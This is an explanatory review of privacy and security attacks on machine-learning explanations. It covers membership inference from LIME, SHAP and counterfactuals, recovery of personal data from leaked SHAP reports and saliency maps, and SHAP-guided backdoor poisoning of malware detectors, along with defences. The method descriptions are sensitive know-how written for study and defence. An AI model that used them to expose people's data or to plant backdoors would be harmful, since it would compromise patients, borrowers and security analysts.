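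In the toy model, if LIME explains the raw score, its weights are (2, 1, −3) for every applicant. Their variance therefore can't distinguish one applicant from another, but the distance can, because it also depends on the constant and the applicant's data. With the score's threshold of 0 in place of 0.5, the formula gives distances of 0.27 and 1.07 for the same two applicants as before.

The attacker first needs some records whose membership they already know, which might come from a leak or from helping to train the model. For example, a hospital that contributed patient records to a shared model knows which ones it supplied. The attacker uses these records to find out whether members lie closer to the boundary or further from it, and to set a threshold. Testing each person then takes one query.

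The table shows the share of correct guesses; random guessing gives 50%. NICE builds a counterfactual from the nearest real record with a different prediction. Growing Spheres samples at increasing distances from the record until the prediction changes. The gap attack uses no explanation.

| Data | Gap attack | LIME | NICE | Wachter search | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping) | 69.2% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
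| Location (places visited) | 66.1% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Texas-100 (hospital stays) | 65.2% | 64.0% | 62.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% |
| Adult (census) | not given | near chance | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.2% |

The 95% figure is for shopping histories. On the hospital data, XposedMIA did slightly worse with LIME and NICE than the gap attack, but unlike the gap attack, it doesn't need to know which procedure the patient really had. The Wachter search and Growing Spheres revealed considerably more. For two methods that produce counterfactual images, attack success rates on small photographs were between 65.5% and 84.3%.

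The claim that 30 known records are enough also needs qualification. The runs in the table used 270 to 300 members and as many non-members to set the threshold. A separate test with the Wachter search on the shopping data reached 92.8% with 30 of each, so a small number can be enough, at least on data where the attack works well.

On the hospital data, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 95.9% of non-members but only 78.4% of members, probably because members were further from the decision boundary and the search stopped before reaching it. A patient for whom the service returns no counterfactual is therefore more likely to have been in the training data.

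XposedMIA shows that LIME's output as a whole can reveal membership, and that Shokri and colleagues' negative result was about the variance of LIME's weights. It doesn't prove their measurements wrong, because the two groups attacked different models and used different signals.

### Counterfactual distance in credit and diabetes data

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) had already used counterfactual distance for membership inference, with mixed results. Its stronger attack trains many imitation models on data from the same population and checks whether a person's counterfactual distance is unusual for someone outside the training data.

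The attack worked best on HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, with the CCHVAE recourse method. It had an AUC of 0.679 and found 5.13% of members at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. On the census and diabetes data, AUCs were between 0.497 and 0.510, practically chance. Results on HELOC were also weaker with other recourse methods.

Whether 5.13% is a serious leak depends on how many of the people the attacker tests are members, meaning their records were in the training data. If half are members, about 84% of the people flagged will be too, but if only one in 100 is, that share falls to about 5%. Most published tests use lists that are half members. If an insurer checked all its customers against a clinic's model, a much smaller share of those flagged would be members.

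On HELOC, CCHVAE also reversed the expected pattern, with members closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were to theirs. The method generates counterfactuals with a second model that has learned what typical records look like, and such models tend to produce records that resemble their training data. An attacker who assumed that members are always further away would have mistaken members for non-members and vice versa, which is why XposedMIA determines the direction from known records.

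### What makes an explanation leak

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 explanation methods on photographs and traffic signs. The attacker sees only the explanation of an image and trains a classifier to tell from it whether the image was in the training data. The study measured the share of training images the attacker identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images, where guessing would identify 0.1%.

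On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the attack identified 10.3% of members from LIME explanations and 5.0% from SHAP. Ben Hmida and colleagues had applied the older approach of Shokri and colleagues to LIME explanations from the same kind of image model, and its guesses were correct 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. This evidence against LIME's supposed safety came ten months before XposedMIA.

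They found three properties that predict leakage better than the name of the method does:

- Sparsity: the explanation gives nearly all the importance to a few features.
- Outliers: some of its values are extremely large.
- Sensitivity: it changes a lot when the input changes slightly.

The defences target these properties. For methods with no settings to adjust, the service caps extreme values, sets very small ones to zero and adds random noise. For the others, it looks for settings that leak less, such as dividing an image into fewer, larger patches before running LIME. Leakage fell by between 46.5% and 95%. With LIME on CIFAR-10, the share of members found dropped from 10.3% to 0.12%. The defences worked less well for Anchors, which looks for a small set of features that is enough to fix the prediction. On CIFAR-100, the attack still identified 20% of members from Anchors explanations,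 down from 43%.

Ben Hmida and colleagues report an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%, but they measured usefulness by how stable the explanation is under small changes to the input. An explanation that never changes would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to a doctor. A hospital would also want to know whether the altered explanation still identifies what the model used.

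The size of the leak is also uncertain. When the attacker practised on members and non-members from the same source, the attack found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members across the seven methods tested. The much higher rates came from practising with non-members from a different source, so the attack may have partly learned to recognise unfamiliar kinds of image, which is easier than recognising members.

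### Counterfactuals that copy real patients

In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) tested whether counterfactuals improve an attack that uses imitation models. One of their two datasets contains 14,980 brainwave (EEG) readings, from which a network predicts whether a person's eyes are open or closed. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack's accuracy rose from 58% without counterfactuals to 77% with them. The difference is a fairly direct measure of what the explanations added. But each record is a single reading, so finding one in the training data reveals no diagnosis.

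The counterfactuals came from NICE, which may partly explain the increase. A counterfactual built from a real record can keep many of that record's values, so the service may be revealing parts of its training data with each counterfactual it returns.

Some explanation methods return a real person's record unchanged. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted, and the explanation shows the most similar patient with a good prognosis, a 60-year-old woman from the same small town, along with her medications and HIV diagnosis. Anyone who recognises her from her age and town learns her diagnosis and what medications she takes. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) calls such attempts to extract private attributes explanation linkage attacks. The attacker needs only outside information that matches part of the record, not an overfitted model or a threshold.

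One remedy is to release a counterfactual only if at least k people share its identifying details. Replacing exact ages with ranges, for instance, makes more people match. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested this remedy with k = 2. In most cases, the remedy protected sensitive attributes better, but it greatly reduced the number of counterfactuals that still changed the model's decision. Using an artificial record instead of a real one may not be safe either. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) applies attacks developed for synthetic data to counterfactuals.

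Influence-based explanations expose training records most directly, because they answer a query with the records that most affected the prediction. Shokri and colleagues found that when the query is itself a training record, the explanation often includes it, which proves that it was in the training set. By choosing queries carefully, they recovered almost the whole training set when the data had many features. Records from minorities were at particular risk, since unusual records tend to have more influence on a model. A developer may need these explanations to find mislabelled scans, but an outside user should not receive them.

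### How much of the evidence is medical

Most of these experiments used shopping histories, census records, credit data or photographs. Only two of the datasets contain hospital patients' records, and both are public benchmarks.

| Data | Study | What the attacker used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | Shokri and colleagues | Variance of gradients | Better than guessing |
| Texas hospital stays | Shokri and colleagues | Variance of LIME weights | No better than guessing |
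| Texas hospital stays | Hamdache and colleagues | Distance from LIME | 64.0% correct |
| Texas hospital stays | Hamdache and colleagues | Distance from counterfactuals | 62.7–82.0% correct |
| Diabetic patients | Shokri and colleagues | Variance of gradients | No better than guessing |
| Diabetic patients | Pawelczyk and colleagues | Distance from counterfactuals | AUC of 0.500–0.505 |
| EEG readings | Ezzeddine and colleagues | Counterfactuals added to another attack | 58% to 77% correct |

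The attacks failed on the diabetes data, where membership would reveal more because every patient has the disease. The Texas files cover hospital patients in general, so membership mainly shows that someone had a hospital stay between 2006 and 2009.

A hospital's model may not resemble the diabetes model. Genetic tests and scans have thousands of features, and studies of rare diseases have few patients, which makes overfitting more likely. None of the experiments above attacked a model trained on medical images. A hospital can probably best judge its exposure by comparing its model's accuracy on training patients and on new ones, then testing these attacks on the explanations it plans to release.

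### Hiding the confidence scores

Older membership attacks relied on the model's confidence scores, so one defence is to round the scores, add noise to them or return only the predicted label. This does little if the service still returns explanations, because XposedMIA works without confidence scores and the attack by Ben Hmida and colleagues uses neither the scores nor the label.

An explanation can also reveal a score that the service hides. Because of SHAP's local accuracy, adding the refused applicant's SHAP values to the average applicant's score of 0.5 gives the applicant's score of −1. LIME's weights and constant similarly give an estimate of the model's probability. A service could return LIME's weights without the constant, which would remove one of the numbers XposedMIA needs, but the variance would still be available.

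Removing the explanations as well would slow an attack but not rule it out. Hamdache and colleagues cite a method that reaches 80.3% on the Texas data using only predicted labels, with about 10,000 queries per patient. Their own attack reached 82.0% with one query per patient, using explanations from Growing Spheres. The two attacks may not have targeted the same model, but the comparison suggests that explanations help this attacker mainly by reducing the number of queries needed.

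### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the effect of individual records on the model, which is the cause of the leak. In each step of ordinary training, the program calculates how each record would adjust the model's weights and applies the average adjustment. The usual private method first limits the size of each record's adjustment, then adds random noise to the total. The limit prevents an unusual patient's record from changing the model too much. Ezzeddine and colleagues used a limit of 1.5, so an adjustment of size 10 would be scaled down to 1.5.

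A number ε describes the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more protection. Pawelczyk and colleagues state a limit that applies to every possible attacker:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's success on members and on non-members. With ε = 0.1, no attack can exceed about 55%. With ε = 1, the limit is about 82%, and with ε = 8 it is above 99.9%, which is no real restriction. Private training with a large ε may still reduce leakage in practice, but only experiments can show by how much.

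Ben Hmida and colleagues ran such experiments with ε between 8 and 10, which reduced the models' usefulness by 2.5% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, the share of members found from LIME explanations fell from 10.3% to zero. With Anchors it fell only from 45% to 42%, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 43% to 62%. If the attack worked partly by detecting that images came from a different source, that would help explain why private training didn't stop it.

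The guarantee also covers only what a service computes from the privately trained model, not an explainer that uses the original records, as NICE does when it looks for a similar patient. ProtoDash, which explains a prediction by showing representative examples, leaked almost as much on CIFAR-10 after private training (13.8%) as before (14.9%). For the guarantee to hold, the explainer must use only public or artificial records, or be differentially private itself. Private training also doesn't protect a patient whose record was not in the training data but who appears in an explanation report.

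Pawelczyk and colleagues add that private training can move the decision boundary, which may make recourse harder. In medicine, the loss of accuracy probably matters more. A less accurate cancer model can harm every patient it assesses, while private training protects the patients who supplied its data. A hospital may do better to give explanations only to its own clinicians and use private training only for models that outsiders can query.

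## Leaked explanation reports and the recovery of personal data

A hospital that shows explanations of its predictions only to clinicians still has to store them, and an intruder may copy them. A refused borrower may post a SHAP chart online to ask what it means. Either way, the attacker gets an explanation written for someone else and can try to recover the data behind it. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, add that companies may send explanations to outside firms for analysis.

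A leaked explanation report can reveal personal data even if it looks harmless. Luo and colleagues note that Google's demonstration showed only the Shapley values, while IBM's also showed the person's data. A thief could read the data directly from a report like IBM's but would have to work it out from the Shapley values in one like Google's.

### From a Shapley value back to the data

In the toy loan model, an attacker could recover the refused applicant's data exactly by dividing each SHAP value by its feature's weight and adding the feature's average. Toma and Kikuchi, in *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI*, prove that exact recovery is possible for any linear model, even if the attacker knows neither the weights nor the reference record. For a model with n features, the attacker can submit n + 1 suitably varied records, collect their exact SHAP values and fit a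 linear formula that converts the values in anyone's report back into that person's data without error.

Dividing by a weight no longer works if the model is nonlinear. Suppose the lender's score contains −3·debt² instead of −3·debt, and the average applicant's debt is still 0.5. The attacker can submit several made-up debt values and record the results.

| Debt submitted | SHAP value for debt |
|---|---|
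| 0.8 | −1.17 |
| 0.9 | −1.68 |
| 1.0 | −2.25 |
| 1.1 | −2.88 |

A stolen report with a value of −2 must belong to someone whose debt is between 0.9 and 1.0, at about 0.96. The attacker can infer this because the value keeps falling as debt rises. If debts below 0.5 had no effect on the model's output, everyone with such a debt would get the same value, and the attacker couldn't tell them apart.

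Another problem is that different records can have the same SHAP values when features interact. If a model multiplies two features and the reference record is (0, 0), each feature gets half the product. The records (1, 4) and (2, 2) therefore both produce the SHAP values (2, 2), so even exact values don't identify the record. Luo and colleagues saw no such collisions in their experiments. They report this only as an observation, which replaced a theorem after they found an error in its proof. An attacker who knows which records are common can still often make a good guess.

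Commercial tools usually approximate Shapley values, because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. Luo and colleagues estimate how much an approximate value discloses about its feature. If both the values and their errors follow a normal distribution, the information in bits is

I = ½ · log₂(σₛ² / σₑ²),

where σₛ² is the variance of the SHAP value and σₑ² the variance of the error. If the first is 16 times the second, the value provides 2 bits, roughly enough to place a person in the correct quarter of the population. The information reaches zero only when the SHAP values vary no more than the errors do, and such an explanation would be useless.

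### Tests on Google, Microsoft and IBM tools

Luo and colleagues placed their own models on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and ran IBM's software locally, so the records they attacked came from public datasets. They tested two attackers, both of whom practise on their own queries before decoding a stolen explanation report.

The first attacker has background data, meaning records of other people from the same population, as a competing bank might. This attacker submits the records, collects the SHAP values, and trains a small neural network to reconstruct records from the values.

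The second attacker has no background data and submits random records. For each feature, this attacker finds at least 30 random records whose SHAP values are close to the stolen SHAP value, and averages the feature's values in those records. If those values span more than 40% of the feature's range, the attacker makes no estimate.

With 100 queries, the first attacker's estimates were off by an average of 10% of a feature's range, and the second attacker's by 14%. More queries helped only slightly. On a credit-card dataset, going from 100 queries to 1,600 reduced the errors for a neural network by 3 and 5 percentage points.

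Luo and colleagues also report a "success rate" for the second attacker, but this is the share of features the attacker estimated, whether or not the estimates were accurate. The table gives this share for two of their datasets. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Data and model | IBM | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers, neural network | 88% | 93% | 98% |
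| Bank customers, boosted trees | 34% | 34% | 60% |
| Diabetic patients, neural network | 89% | 100% | 83% |
| Diabetic patients, boosted trees | 41% | 40% | 54% |

The type of model made more difference than the vendor. A neural network's output tends to change smoothly with an important feature, which suits an attack that averages similar records, while a tree model's output changes in jumps. The comparison between vendors is uncertain. The paper gives the number of queries as 1,000, but both Google results for diabetic patients are identical to results it reports elsewhere for 1,600.

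How much the explanations contributed depends on how well an attacker could guess without them. On US census data, the first attacker's average error was 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. Copying the figures of a randomly chosen person gave an error of 0.193. Guessing each feature's median would do better, but its error can't be less than half that of random copying, or about 0.097. The SHAP values therefore helped the attacker. Luo and colleagues did not test an attacker who sees only the model's prediction, so their results don't show how much the SHAP values reveal beyond the prediction itself.

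### Why important features are easiest to recover

An error of 0.1 in a SHAP value from the toy model shifts the recovered savings figure by 0.1 but the recovered debt by only 0.03, because debt has three times the weight. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial dataset they built, in which three of 12 features mattered and the rest were noise. The first attacker's average errors were between 0.041 and 0.058 for the three important features, and between 0.118 and 0.132 for the others. An attacker therefore learns most about the features that most influenced the decision. For a loan, this is likely to be income or debt, and for a diagnosis it may be a test result.

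How much LIME discloses is less clear. On the census data, Luo and colleagues' attack had an error of 0.188 with LIME, barely better than copying a random person's values. Toma and Kikuchi tried a similar attack on three datasets and five types of model. LIME disclosed less than SHAP on average, but the attack beat random guessing for every type of model. The version of LIME may matter, since on the toy model one version returns the SHAP values and another returns only the weights.

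Toma and Kikuchi also found that the attack's accuracy depended on the algorithm used to train the attacker's network. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is safe, because the attacker's network may have been badly trained.

### Rebuilding a face from a saliency map

A SHAP report on a loan gives one number per feature, while a saliency map also shows where each score belongs in the image. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this spatial information to reconstruct photographs of faces. In its main scenario, an attacker steals the predictions and saliency maps of an emotion recognition system, such as one that monitors students or tired drivers, and wants to identify the people whose faces it analysed.

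The attacker trains a network on other photographs to reconstruct a picture from a prediction and its explanation map. The simplest version converted the map into a list of numbers, which discards information about which pixels are neighbours. Another version kept the map as a grid and passed its details directly to the matching part of the new picture. This produced better faces, and combining the two versions worked best.

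The types of explanation differed in how much they helped the attacker. From least to most useful, the order was:

1. the prediction alone
2. layer-wise relevance propagation
3. the gradient
4. Grad-CAM
5. gradient × input

In the toy loan model, the gradient discloses nothing about the applicant, but gradient × input contains the applicant's figures multiplied by the weights, so anyone who knows the weights can recover the figures by division. Grad-CAM falls between the two because it uses the network's internal activity, which is a processed version of the image. Its maps had only 16 × 16 points for faces of 128 × 128 pixels, yet they helped recover the faces more than full-size gradients did. Zhao and colleagues used small networks to keep the Grad-CAM maps from becoming coarser, so maps from deeper networks may disclose less.

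The researchers scored the rebuilt faces by measures including pixel difference, visual similarity (SSIM), and whether a separate classifier recognised the person. Recognition is the measure closest to the actual harm. In the emotion scenario, the classifier recognised people up to 33 times as often when the attacker had a saliency map as when the attacker had only the prediction. That factor rose to 39 with a separate map for each emotion, and to 42 with the individual internal maps that Grad-CAM combines.

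These factors are large partly because an emotion reveals almost nothing about identity. The dataset contains 115 people, so a random guess is right about 0.9% of the time. If the attack without maps was about that accurate, a 33-fold improvement would mean recognising about 29% of people. When the system's task was to identify celebrities, its predictions already helped the attacker, and saliency maps improved recognition by a factor of at most 2.4. The attacker's training photographs also came from the same collections as the victims' and probably included other pictures of the same people, which a real attacker might not have.

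Better explanations may disclose more personal data. Explanation maps that concentrated on the face helped the attacker more than maps that highlighted the background. Withholding the maps reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an attacker can train a substitute model and learn to guess the missing map from the prediction. Using guessed maps improved recognition by a factor of up to 2.15.

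### Race and sex that the model never received

An attacker may want only one sensitive fact about a person, such as their race or sex. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained a classifier on explanations for people whose race and sex were known, then used it to predict these attributes from other people's explanations. They tested four explanation methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, on neural networks for four datasets.

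In one experiment, the networks never received race or sex as inputs, but other features can still act as proxies for them, so explanations may differ between groups. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for this attack and an earlier one that used only predictions. The ranges cover the four explanation methods.

| Data | Race: explanations | Race: predictions | Sex: explanations | Sex: predictions |
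|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.63–0.65 | 0.64 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 0.79–0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.75 |
| Law students | 0.93–0.96 | 0.96 | 0.54–0.70 | 0.72 |

The explanations have a consistent advantage only on the census data. Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations are a stronger attack surface than predictions, but these figures don't support that conclusion for models that never receive race or sex. Removing the two features doesn't hide them, and an attacker can infer them about as well from the prediction as from the explanation.

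Some of the high scores may not reflect much skill either. With one method, the attack on COMPAS identified every man, and 81% of the people it labeled as men were men. An attacker who labeled everyone a man would get the same result if 81% of the defendants were men.

The conclusion holds up better for models that receive race and sex as inputs. On COMPAS, inferring race from explanations gave F1 scores of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.69 from predictions. On the census data, the scores for sex were 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.79. A lender that uses a sensitive feature should therefore assume that a leaked report discloses its value.

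### Why private training doesn't help

Differentially private training protects only the training records, while the explainer computes a report directly from the record of the person it concerns.

Suppose private training changes the toy model's weights from (2, 1, −3) to (1.9, 1.2, −2.8). The refused applicant's SHAP value for debt becomes −1.4 instead of −1.5. The noise from private training doesn't make this value harder to decode, because the attacker practises on the model the lender uses. They learn the new weight, divide −1.4 by −2.8, add 0.5 and again get a debt of 1.

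Luo and colleagues found that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network to reduce overfitting, generally made their attacks more accurate. They suggest that this is because dropout smooths the model's response to each feature.

A privacy guarantee could instead protect the person whose record is being explained. Luo and colleagues object that any two people would have to receive nearly indistinguishable explanations, making them useless. A looser guarantee would allow larger differences, and so more leakage. Oksuz and colleagues still listed formal protection for the explained record as an open problem in 2026.

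### Rounding and noise

Luo and colleagues rounded each SHAP value to one of 5, 10 or 20 levels, but this hardly changed the accuracy of the first attacker, who has background data. Even with five levels, the census data's 14 features allow about 6 billion possible reports, so two people rarely get the same one. Rounding did hamper the second attacker, who decodes each feature separately.

Publishing only the most important values protects the features left out, but not those included. On the census data, the first attacker's error was 0.082 when the report included only the top fifth of the features and 0.091 when it included all of them.

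Adding noise should work better here than against model copying, since a thief usually has only one report per person and can't average out the errors. But noise can also mislead the applicant. Suppose the lender adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the refused applicant's SHAP values of (1, −1, −1.5). The thief's estimate of the debt would typically be off by only 0.1, but about 12% of such reports would rank savings ahead of debt as the main reason for the refusal, and the applicant might then work on the wrong problem.

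Research on such defences is at an early stage. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) describe a lack of defences against known privacy attacks on explanations. Oksuz and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Allana and Dara, that added noise to explanations and measured the success of attribute inference, the faithfulness of the explanations and the usefulness of the model. In *Conceptualisation and Implementation of Human-centric Privacy Preserving Framework for Explainable AI*, Allana reports that existing privacy methods make systems less useful.

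### Handling stored reports

Preventing reports from leaking is probably more effective. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encrypting them, giving each employee access only to the reports they need, logging who opens them and limiting how long the organisation keeps them. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also recommends role-based access, query limits and monitoring. These are standard security measures, and Oksuz and colleagues class access control and retention limits as proposals rather than defences tested against these attacks.

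Limiting queries is less useful, because the attackers in Luo and colleagues' study succeeded with 100 queries. Removing names from the reports is also weak protection, since a recovered age, occupation and income may be enough to identify someone.

Deleting reports sooner reduces the number that a single breach can expose. A lender may have to keep some record of the reasons it gave, but it can store the sentence it sent to the applicant and delete the numbers behind it. A thief who reads "Debt too high, savings too low" learns little more than roughly which side of the average the applicant was on. This wording also limits the damage if the applicant posts the letter online, which the lender's access controls can't prevent.

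Old reports may also become harder to decode after the lender replaces its model, because a new attacker can practise only on the current one. This protection is unreliable if the two models are similar or if an attacker saved the old model's outputs.

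## Explanations in malware and intrusion detection

Malware writers may want to read the explanation for a flagged file to learn how it was detected. They can release a changed version the same day, whereas loan applicants may need months to act on an explanation. The harm also differs from that in lending or medicine, where a stolen explanation harms the borrower or patient it describes.

### What analysts learn from an explanation

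Many malware detectors analyze a file without running it. They extract features such as its size, the number of sections and the number of web addresses it contains, and a model turns these into a score. Intrusion detectors do something similar with network traffic, using features such as failed logins.

An analyst can't decide what to do next from a score alone. *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2020) argues that security experts need far more than a yes or no from a model. Suppose an intrusion detector gives the average session a score of 0.2 and one employee's session a score of 0.9. SHAP might attribute 0.5 of the difference to failed logins, 0.3 to the late hour and −0.1 to a familiar device. If the employee was travelling and had forgotten a password, the analyst can close the alert.

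LIME produces a similar list. Gradient methods are mainly for neural networks. If the network takes a file's raw bytes as input, a saliency map can show the analyst which part of the program to examine first.

Adding up a feature's SHAP values over many files shows how much the detector relies on it in general. A developer might discover from these totals that the detector recognises malware mostly by its date, because all the malware in the training data came from the same year. An attacker can use the same totals to learn which features the detector treats as signs of malware and which as signs of harmless software.

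Knowing which few of a detector's thousands of features matter helps an attacker with evasion, which means changing a malicious file until the detector passes it. It also helps the attacker poison the detector's training data. Poisoning takes more preparation, but one successful attack can let many different malicious files through.

### Poisoning with harmless files

Security companies need millions of example files to train malware detectors, and they get many of them from platforms where anyone can submit one. Existing antivirus programs label the files, so an attacker can't submit malware marked as harmless. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker can instead submit harmless programs that share a particular combination of feature values. A detector trained on these programs learns to treat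 the combination as a sign of harmless software, and later classifies malware that has it as harmless. This backdoor changes only the prediction, unlike the backdoors that falsify saliency maps.

Poisoning a small share of the training data can be enough because few other files have the pattern. If 6,000 poisoned files are added to 600,000 others, they make up about 1% of the data. But if only 100 of the other files have the pattern, the poisoned files make up 98% of the examples from which the detector learns about it.

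Severi and colleagues used SHAP to choose features that strongly influenced the detector. Some of the patterns they built from these features were unusual combinations, which few genuine files contradict. Others were combinations already common in harmless software, chosen so that the poisoned files would blend in.

The attack was tested on Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. The last column counts only malware that the detector caught before the attack, so its values would be 100% without poisoning.

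| Data | Detector | Features in the pattern | Training data poisoned | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER (1.1 million Windows files) | Boosted trees | 8 of 2,351 | 1% | 2.8% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 32 of 2,351 | 1% | 5.1% |
| Contagio (10,000 PDFs) | Random forest | 30 of 135 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Drebin (129,013 Android apps) | Linear model | 30 of about 545,000 | 2% | 42.9% |

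For the EMBER results in the table, the attacker could change any feature. The PDF and Android attacks are more realistic because they used only features that the researchers could change in real files.

Just 1,500 poisoned files, 0.25% of the EMBER training data, reduced the boosted trees' detection of marked malware to 31%. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so the usual tests would not have revealed the attack. More poison did not always help the attacker. When the malware was marked with an unusual pattern of 16 features, the neural network detected 21% of it after 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, but 54% after 2% was poisoned.

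### How much the explanations contributed

Severi and colleagues did not test a pattern made of randomly chosen features, so these experiments don't show how much the attack depends on SHAP. Some patterns chosen without SHAP might work too, since a model can learn to associate almost any consistent pattern with a label.

They compared two ways of choosing the values in a pattern after SHAP had picked the features. One used SHAP again, and the other took the rarest value of each feature. The table shows the share of marked malware still detected with 1% poisoning, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

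| Detector and pattern size | Values chosen with SHAP | Rarest values |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 4 features | 40.3% | 30.9% |
| Boosted trees, 8 features | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Neural network, 32 features | 20.4% | 12.1% |

SHAP was the better guide to values in only one of these three cases. Indirect evidence suggests that it matters more for choosing features. In *XRand*, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack with explanations deliberately altered to misreport which features were most important. On boosted trees with 1% poisoning, the attack's success rate fell from 77.8% to 10.2%. This result compares attackers with accurate and misleading explanations, not attackers with and without explanations.

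### A changed program must still run

An attacker can make any pixel slightly brighter and still have a valid image. Most features of a program can't be adjusted this way. A file can't have 4.02 sections, and changing one byte of its code may stop it from running. Small numerical changes like those that alter the saliency map of an X-ray may therefore not correspond to any working file.

Features also depend on one another. Adding a writable section increases both the number of writable sections and the total number of sections, so an attacker can't set the two independently. Many EMBER features are hashes, which combine many properties into a few counts and are hard to reverse. Severi and colleagues found that only 35 of the 2,351 features were directly editable, and kept 17 after removing those that conflicted.

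A change to a file can be large without anyone noticing. A visibly distorted scan would alarm a radiologist, but few people would notice that a program had grown by a megabyte if it still worked.

Severi and colleagues applied their patterns to 100 harmless and 100 malicious Windows files and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated computer for observing suspicious programs. With the pattern made for boosted trees, 75 harmless files could be modified, and all of them still behaved harmlessly. Of the malicious files, 93 showed malicious behaviour before the changes, but only 47 could be modified and still showed it afterwards. The most common obstacle was that a file was already larger than the pattern required.

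Losing half of the malware would be a serious problem for an attacker who needed one specific program to work, but less so for one with thousands to choose from. An attacker who writes new software can also design it to fit the pattern.

These limits make poisoning more practical than the gradual adjustments that work on images. The attacker can build a pattern from values that already occur in real files, and test it before submitting anything. Gradual adjustment also works badly against tree-based detectors, because their output changes only in jumps and the attacker has no useful gradient to follow.

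### Misleading the detector and the analyst together

An attacker who evades a detector may still have to get past an analyst who reads its explanations. Kuppa and Le-Khac designed an attack for this situation. One version changes both the prediction and the explanation, so that a malicious file gets a "harmless" verdict with an explanation that seems to support it. The other changes only the explanation. The detector still raises an alert, but the altered explanation might lead the analyst to dismiss it.

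Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack targets gradient-based explainers and doesn't need access to the detector's internals. It uses a small dataset to estimate what typical records and explanations look like, then searches for a slight change to a record that moves its explanation towards a chosen target. They reported that both versions of the attack worked on three security datasets.

A later attempt to reproduce the explanation-only version mostly failed. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, had no code from the original study, so they rebuilt the attack from its description. They tried it on 50 records from each of four datasets. It succeeded for four of the online shop records (8%) and none of the phishing, malware or intrusion records. They report that the original success rate was at least 97.5% on 1,000 Android apps.

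The gap doesn't prove the original result was wrong, because the data and the model were different and the rebuilt attack may have lacked something important. But the successful example that Mia and Pritom show is not very threatening. It barely changed the order of the features, and it gave a website's domain name a fractional number of characters, which no real domain can have. They did not test the version of the attack that also misleads the detector.

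### Six attacks on security data

Mia and Pritom's comparison, published in October 2025, covers five other attacks, including several that first appeared in fairness research. Their datasets range from 1,140 online shops to 235,795 web pages, some of them phishing pages. For each dataset, they picked one feature to hide, such as whether a website uses an encrypted connection.

The table gives one example per attack and explainer, except that the two rows in which the attacker alters the record cover several datasets. A rank correlation of 1 means the order of the features did not change.

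| Explainer | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Shuffles the model's scores | The feature fell from second place to last with one version of the attack, but two other versions failed to hide it |
| SHAP | Makes the model detect artificial queries | The feature, first in over 60% of explanations before, mostly fell to lower places |
| SHAP | Selects biased reference records | The feature's importance changed direction with the linear version of SHAP, but changed little with the tree and kernel versions |
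| SHAP | Alters the record | Rank correlation of 0.92 to 1 |
| LIME | Makes the model detect artificial queries | The feature fell from third place to outside the top five |
| LIME | Retrains the model | The feature's average importance fell from 0.35 to 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | Alters the record | 8% success on one dataset and none on the other three |

Someone who controlled the model, its scores or the reference records could easily make both SHAP and LIME produce misleading explanations. Retraining lowered the model's F1 score on the intrusion data from 82.1% to 76.9%, which a buyer might notice, but scores on the other datasets stayed about the same.

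In security, the supplier usually controls the model. A supplier could use fairwashing to hide that an expensive detector relies on a crude clue, and *Deceiving Post-Hoc Explainable AI (XAI) Methods in Network Intrusion Detection* warns that such attacks could undermine audits of network security systems. Malware authors and intruders normally control only their own files and traffic, so they are limited to the attacks that failed, which alter a single record.

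That is reassuring for analysts, but the tests were limited. The search for altered records took about 22 hours for 50 malware records with integrated gradients. With SHAP, Mia and Pritom typically allowed 500 steps for simple models but only 20 for neural networks. An attacker with more time might do better, but many of the altered values were already unrealistic, and more steps alone would not fix that.

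### Keeping explanations internal

The simplest defence is to show explanations only to the organisation's own analysts. This removes an attacker's easiest source of information, but the attacker can often compute explanations without the defender's help.

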